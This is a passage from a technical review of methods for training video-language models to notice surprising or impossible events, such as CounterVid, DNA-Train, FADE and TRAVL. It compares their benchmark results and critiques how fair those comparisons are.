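| The original with half its frames masked | 52.1% |
| A black video | 50.2% |

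The researchers conclude that reversal works best because it disrupts the order of events. But 67.2% is also VistaDPO's main yes-or-no score on EventHallusion, and 54.3% is its main score on VideoHallucer. The comparison covers both benchmarks, so the 13-point advantage could come from comparing scores on two different tests. The main method also keeps random videos, which would be strange if reversed ones worked so much better. When the researchers varied the rejected clip instead of the whole video, reversal scored 61.1%, below the 64.8% for a segment of the same video without the event.

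Familiarity with reversal could explain the final model's result if the model used reversed videos, but not if it used random ones. Swapping whole segments while still playing each one forwards, as Ahn and colleagues did with the campfire, would avoid this problem because nothing moves backwards. It would also be closer to an unexpected order, since some reversed videos look ordinary.

Tuning that improves answers about reversed videos may not improve video descriptions. On a separate captioning test, Video-LLaVA scored 2.5 out of 5 for temporal understanding before tuning, 2.6 with VistaDPO and 2.0 with Hound-DPO.

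### Successors to TPO

Later methods make order or timing a more explicit part of training:

- *TEMPLE* (2025) is close to TPO. It uses a model's answer to a clean video as the preferred answer and its answer to a corrupted version as the rejected one, without a separate language model as judge. The argument about guesses applies here too.
- *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs* (2025) uses shuffled videos. In one experiment, the rejected answer for the original video becomes the preferred answer for the shuffled one. A fixed preference for the usual order then gains little.
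- *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models* (2025) applies preferences to the time interval that a model gives as evidence as well as to its answer.
- *COMET* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and includes a small share of reversed videos, so that the model has to decide which direction it is watching. Reversed videos would be a poor test of this model, because it has practised on them.

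Poppi and colleagues also build pairs from generated clips in different orders. No published scores for these methods seem to separate expected from unexpected orders.

NOAH already includes one suitable test. Lee and colleagues asked models whether the inserted clip came before or after a neighbouring event. They paired questions with opposite answers and gave credit only when the model answered both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

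| Model | Both order questions correct |
|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% |
| LongVA | 26.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.2% |

LongVA, one of TPO's two base models, did about as well as guessing. Lee and colleagues did not test the version tuned with TPO, but anyone could now run both. Both versions should receive the same frames, and more than the 16 that LongVA had in this test, because the videos average 199 seconds and 16 frames leave gaps of about 12 seconds. The comparison would also need questions about the order of events in the original, uncut videos, to show whether TPO helps more when an event is unexpected than when it fits the story.

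## Does training on altered videos improve accuracy on surprising events?

Training on altered videos can greatly improve accuracy on surprising events, at least when the test videos are altered too. The largest gains come from reinforcement learning, not preference tuning, on edited videos that show such events directly. The evidence that training on altered videos helps with surprising events in natural footage is much weaker.

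Researchers have altered videos for training in two main ways. CounterVid, by Poppi and colleagues, consists of generated clips that show different but plausible actions. DualityForge, the editing system behind DualityVidQA-Test, is the only one of the two that deliberately creates events that violate prior expectations. It changes real videos so that many of them break common sense.

### How CounterVid makes its clips

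Each set of clips starts from one frame of a real video:

1. A program picks the frame that best matches the video's caption.
2. Claude proposes several actions that could plausibly follow, then discards any that are unrealistic or too similar to each other.
3. An image editor turns the frame into a picture of how each action ends. Claude checks the result, and the editor gets up to five attempts.
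4. A video generator makes a clip of about three seconds that leads from the first picture to the last.

The researchers could use one frame of a girl holding a bicycle to generate clips in which she rides off, rings the bell or lowers the kickstand. They then discard the real video, so all the training clips are generated. The dataset has 26,167 preference pairs. About half concern which action a clip shows, and the rest concern the order of several clips joined together.

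Because Claude removes implausible actions, the set should contain no impossible events. Some actions, such as tipping over a bowl of popcorn, are less usual than others, but nobody rated how expected each action was.

CounterVid does prevent a model from lowering its average loss by favouring the usual action without using the video, as do the paired images of Liu and colleagues. In a text preference about an action, the rejected answer is the caption of another clip from the same frame, chosen at random. On average, "She rides off" is therefore rejected for the other clips as often as it is preferred for its own.

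The main weakness is that the generator sometimes fails to produce the intended action. Human reviewers judged the labels correct for 87.8% of 300 sampled items, ambiguous for 6.8% and wrong for 5.4%. Of the 46 items with an incorrect or ambiguous label or poor picture quality, 39 failed to show the intended action. In one of these, someone is supposed to slide a sheet of graph paper, but the paper stays still. A training pair like this rewards the model for reporting an action that never happens, which is the error the method is meant to reduce.

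### MixDPO against other training

Poppi and colleagues train on these pairs with MixDPO, which adds two losses:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}}
$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss on text preferences, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}}$ is the loss on pairs with the same answer but different videos. The weight $\lambda$ is 1, and 70% of the pairs are visual preferences. Varying $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2 made almost no difference on CounterVid's own test.

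The table gives average scores on EventHallusion's natural footage and VideoHallu's synthetic videos.

| Training | InternVL3-9B, EventHallusion | InternVL3-9B, VideoHallu | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EventHallusion | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VideoHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 64.6% | 26.5% | 70.1% | 38.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.0% | 27.4% | 66.7% | 39.0% |
| PaMi-VDPO | 58.6% | 30.7% | 68.3% | 38.7% |
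| DPO with text preferences | 73.5% | 25.5% | 72.7% | 39.8% |
| MixDPO | 73.7% | 25.7% | 72.5% | 39.3% |

MixDPO raised InternVL3-9B's EventHallusion score by 9.1 points, but its VideoHallu score fell by 0.8. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both scores rose slightly. The VideoHallu changes could be due to chance, so they provide little evidence that learning to tell plausible actions apart helps with impossible ones.

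Text preferences alone did almost as well as MixDPO on EventHallusion, possibly because CounterVid's text preferences already block the main shortcut, leaving less for the visual preferences to add. Visual preferences helped more with ordering actions. On CounterVid's test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ordered a list of actions correctly 16.5% of the time before tuning, 37.1% with text preferences alone and 43.8% with MixDPO.

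Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The supervised baseline trained only on captions of real videos, so DPO's advantage over it could come from the generated clips as well as from the comparisons between answers. The PaMi-VDPO baseline used cropped and shuffled videos as negatives, whereas the original method usually paired shuffled videos with other clips from the same video. The baseline's results also varied a lot, and on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B it beat MixDPO on EventHallusion by 2 points.

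Poppi and colleagues report only the EventHallusion average, but it is possible to set a rough upper limit on how much of InternVL3-9B's gain came from ordinary videos. If the average counts all 409 yes-or-no questions equally, the model gained about 37 correct answers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the related InternVL3.5-8B missed only 13 of the Misleading questions, which use ordinary videos. If InternVL3-9B started out similar, at most 13 of the 37 came from ordinary videos and at least 24 from videos with rare events. But many of those 24 could be Mix questions, where simply answering "Yes" more often may help.

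### DualityForge's training data

Huang and colleagues, who made DualityVidQA-Test, used the same editing methods to produce 135,168 altered videos for possible use in training. About 64% break common sense and 20% have altered colours or similar visual distortions. In the rest, objects appear, disappear or turn into something else.

Other models wrote the questions and answers using a description of each edit. This reduces the risk, raised earlier for LLaVA-Hound-DPO, that a captioning model misses a surprising event. For example, if the description includes a cup vanishing after two seconds, the model doesn't have to detect that unaided.

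After a first round of training, the researchers used the trained model to filter out about 30% of the samples, which had low-quality video or no correct answers. They found that most of the samples with no correct answers came from failed edits. The filter could not distinguish these from successful edits that the model never detected, so it may also have removed some of the most useful surprising events.

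### How DNA-Train works

The training method, DNA-Train, has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns from about 105,000 questions and answers, with equal numbers of original and edited videos in each batch.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs of videos with multiple-choice questions, built like those in DualityVidQA-Test. The model answers 16 times for each video and receives a reward for each correct choice, plus a smaller one for correct format. This isn't preference tuning, because a program checks each answer against a known solution and nobody has to supply a rejected answer.

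Each answer's advantage measures how much better or worse it did than the model's other attempts:

$$
A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}
$$

$R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over the 16 answers, and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, and we ignore the format reward, the average size of the advantage is

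$$
S = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}
$$

Suppose the model is right 15 times out of 16 on an original video and 8 times out of 16 on the edited one. Then $S$ is 0.48 for the original and 1 for the edit, so the edit has about twice the influence on training. DNA-Train scales both to their average, 0.74. Here, that raises the original's weight, although Huang and colleagues describe the scaling as protection against a bias towards real videos. The increase could be useful, since it should discourage the model from treating every video as strange.

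### Gains on original and edited videos

On DualityVidQA-Test, DNA-Train raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 91.7% to 95.8% on the original videos and from 59.9% to 80.1% on the edited ones. The share of pairs with both answers correct rose from 52.8% to 76.8%. On edited videos that break the laws of physics, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 83.3%, the largest gain of the four categories.

Training raised accuracy about 16 points more on the edited videos than on the originals. This difference is largely a ceiling effect, since training removed almost the same share of errors from both, 49% for the originals and 50% for the edits.

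The two stages contributed very differently to the two tests:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EventHallusion | DualityVidQA-Test, both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 33.5% | 52.8% |
| After the supervised stage | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| After reinforcement learning without balancing | 60.6% | 74.8% |
| After the full DNA-Train method | 61.3% | 76.8% |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain on edited pairs, while supervised fine-tuning produced most of the gain on EventHallusion. Balancing the advantages added only 2 points on the pairs and 0.7 on EventHallusion.

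The 28-point rise on EventHallusion is hard to interpret because the starting score is so low. Poppi and colleagues measured 70.1% for the same untuned model, higher than even the 61.3% that Huang and colleagues report after tuning. Huang and colleagues may have scored the answers differently, and part of the gain could come from the model learning the expected answer format. They don't report the three categories separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain involved rare events.

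### A smaller experiment on VideoHallu

In *VideoHallu*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a small amount of synthetic video can help. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, but rewarded answers for being similar in meaning to a reference answer.

| Training data | VideoHallu accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 3,000 questions on general real videos | 51.5% |
| 1,000 questions on real videos about physics | 52.2% |
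| 800 questions on synthetic videos | 53.4% |
| General real videos, then synthetic videos | 52.1% |
| Real physics videos, then synthetic videos | 54.2% |

The 800 synthetic questions helped more than 3,000 general ones, which suggests that the kind of video matters more than the amount. But the gains are small, and VideoHallu includes questions about things like the number of objects, so the gains may not come from questions about surprising events.

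The category scores aren't enough to settle this, because the untuned and tuned models seem to have answered different numbers of questions. For example, the tuned models' scores on changes over time each match a whole number of correct answers out of 21, but the untuned model's 43.9% doesn't. If the test sets did differ, the overall scores aren't strictly comparable either.

### Finding the event without a hint

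*FADE* tested DNA-Train with answer options, with the question alone and with only a request for a description. It also presents its own training method, built on Huang and colleagues' data. Each cell gives accuracy on the original videos, then on the edited ones:

| Model | With options | Question only | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 91.7% / 59.9% | 94.2% / 21.5% | 92.8% / 12.1% |
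| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DNA-Train | 95.8% / 80.1% | 96.8% / 48.7% | 97.5% / 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 91.7% / 64.4% | 91.1% / 28.7% | 94.3% / 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, FADE | 96.4% / 87.7% | 99.2% / 77.8% | 99.8% / 57.2% |

After DNA-Train, the model chose the right multiple-choice option for four in five edited videos but described the altered event correctly in just over one in four. Training removed 65% of the description errors on original videos but only 18% on edited ones. A camera owner who relies on descriptions would therefore benefit much less than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

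FADE trains for description directly. In its supervised stage, the model learns from the time interval in which the altered event happens, through extra losses that tie its answer to the frames in that interval. Reinforcement learning then removes the hints step by step:

1. The model answers with the question and options.
2. It answers the question without options.
3. It describes the video without a specific question.

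At first, the model earns a reward for a correct answer at a later step only if its earlier answers were also correct. Later rounds start from step 2 and then step 3, so the model has to answer without the earlier hints. It earns a separate reward only if it recognises the edited video as altered and the original as normal.

With the supervised stage alone, the model described both videos in a pair correctly 37.4% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning on all three formats at once raised this to 48.8%, and gradually removing the hints raised it to 57.0%, more than twice GPT-5.6's score. The FADE model described 60.2% of the events correctly on IPV-Bench, a separate set of impossible videos, up from 16.1% before training.

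These large gains in noticing events unprompted suggest that a model needs practice at description to get much better at it. But neither test contains natural footage of rare events. A model trained to find impossible changes may still miss an event that is surprising but physically possible, such as a woman falling off a paddle board.

### Preference tuning on impossible events

Researchers have also tried DPO on videos that break physics. *PhysGame* (2024) uses gameplay videos, in which glitches can produce impossible events. GPT-4o wrote each rejected answer from a single frame, shrunk to a sixteenth of its width and height, and misleading information about the video. Such an answer has to rely heavily on expectation, so the rejected answer should often describe the usual event and the preferred answer the surprising one. The researchers combined the dataset's 34,358 pairs with about 17,000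 from LLaVA-Hound-DPO.

In *PhyDetEx*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether events in a video were physically plausible, using 2,588 pairs that each matched a real video with a generated, implausible one. On their own test, the untuned model had an F1 score of 75.4, the DPO model 77.3 and the best supervised model 83.5. On an existing set of impossible videos, the same three models scored 70.3, 70.9 and 87.8. The researchers suggest that DPO needs more data.

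F1 combines two kinds of error into one number, and the published scores are consistent with treating "plausible" as the positive class. One model in the same study recognised only 2.4% of the implausible videos but still had an F1 score of 71.3, because it accepted nearly all the plausible ones. DPO's F1 score of 70.9 therefore doesn't show whether the model got better at noticing impossible events.

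### Do models learn to recognise editing?

The artefact problem in DualityVidQA-Test also applies to training, since a model can learn to treat signs of editing as signs of something strange. A model that detected editing perfectly would do well on both pair accuracy and FADE's reward for telling the two videos apart, so neither rules this out.

Models already make this association. When Wang and colleagues told InternVL2.5-26B that the videos it was judging were "generated by artificial intelligence", its accuracy on implausible videos rose from 65% to 90%, but its accuracy on plausible videos, all of which were real, fell from 78% to 52%. The added wording made the model more likely to judge ordinary events implausible.

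CounterVid is less vulnerable because both videos in a visual preference pair are generated with the same tools from the same starting frame, so signs of generation alone can't show which one fits the answer. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that leftover artefacts could still provide clues, for example if one kind of action tends to distort hands. They argue that the gains on other tests make artefacts less likely to be the whole explanation. This is reasonable for EventHallusion, which uses natural footage.

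For DualityForge, the improvement on EventHallusion also suggests that the model isn't relying only on artefacts, though the odd starting score weakens this evidence. FADE's descriptions are better evidence, because a flicker might reveal that something is wrong, or even where to look, but the model must still work out that a cup vanished to describe the event correctly.

Wang and colleagues' model didn't simply learn to reject generated footage, even though every generated video in its training data was implausible. Their test is the most direct check of this because it includes generated videos of ordinary events. Of its 250 plausible videos, 148 are real and 102 are generated, so a model that called every generated video implausible could score at most 59% on this half of the test. After supervised fine-tuning, their model scored 89.2%, so it must have accepted at least 75 of the 102 generated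 videos. Its accuracy on implausible videos rose from 57.2% to 75.6%.

DualityVidQA-Test has no equivalent check, though the editing control suggested earlier for a fair split would provide one.

### Do models start to report anomalies in ordinary videos?

A model trained on many strange events may begin to expect them. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a severe case of this with LLaVA-NeXT. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of plausible and implausible videos, then asked it to classify 150 real videos and 150 generated ones that break physics. Their version of the training, also called TRAVL, adds attention layers that follow objects from frame to frame.

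| LLaVA-NeXT | Real videos | Implausible videos | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 98.7% | 10.0% | 0.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.3% | 83.3% | 0.85 |
| TRAVL | 57.3% | 84.0% | 1.18 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the change in accuracy was 127 points higher on implausible videos than on plausible ones. But $d'$ fell slightly, so the model had mostly shifted from calling too many videos plausible to calling too many implausible.

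Motamed and colleagues reply that the untuned model's high score on real videos is misleading, because the model called almost everything plausible. They consider supervised fine-tuning on the same data a fairer baseline, and TRAVL beats it on both halves. This is a good argument for their attention layers, but the final model still called 43% of real videos implausible, which is a practical problem.

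Neither Huang and colleagues nor *FADE* found such a decline. Accuracy on original videos rose after both methods, even in free descriptions. This is strong evidence against a decline on unedited footage. However, a model that had learned to recognise editing would also do well on these videos, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat an ordinary event in a video with glitches or heavy compression.

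The mix of training data seems to matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues compared different mixtures on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training videos | EventHallusion | DualityVidQA-Test, both correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 52.8% |
| Originals only | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| Edited only | 57.5% | 13.1% |
| Originals and edits in pairs | 49.0% | 70.6% |

Training only on edited videos gave by far the worst pair accuracy, probably because the model began to report something strange in the original videos too. It also gave the best EventHallusion score, so a developer who tested only on EventHallusion would have chosen this version.

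Wang and colleagues found the same problem in a more extreme form. When they trained only on implausible videos, their model classified every implausible test video correctly and every plausible one incorrectly. When they trained on equal numbers of both, from matched pairs, its accuracy was 98.3% on implausible videos and 70.8% on plausible ones. With their full training set, accuracy was 86.4% on implausible videos and 87.1% on plausible ones.

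False alarms matter more in real use than in a balanced test, because unusual events are rare. Suppose a camera records 1,000 clips and 10 show something strange. At TRAVL's accuracy, the owner would get about 8 correct alerts and 423 false ones. Cameras aren't normally used to check whether clips obey the laws of physics, so the false-alarm rate in practice could be much lower, but even 5% would produce about 50 false alerts for every 8 correct ones.
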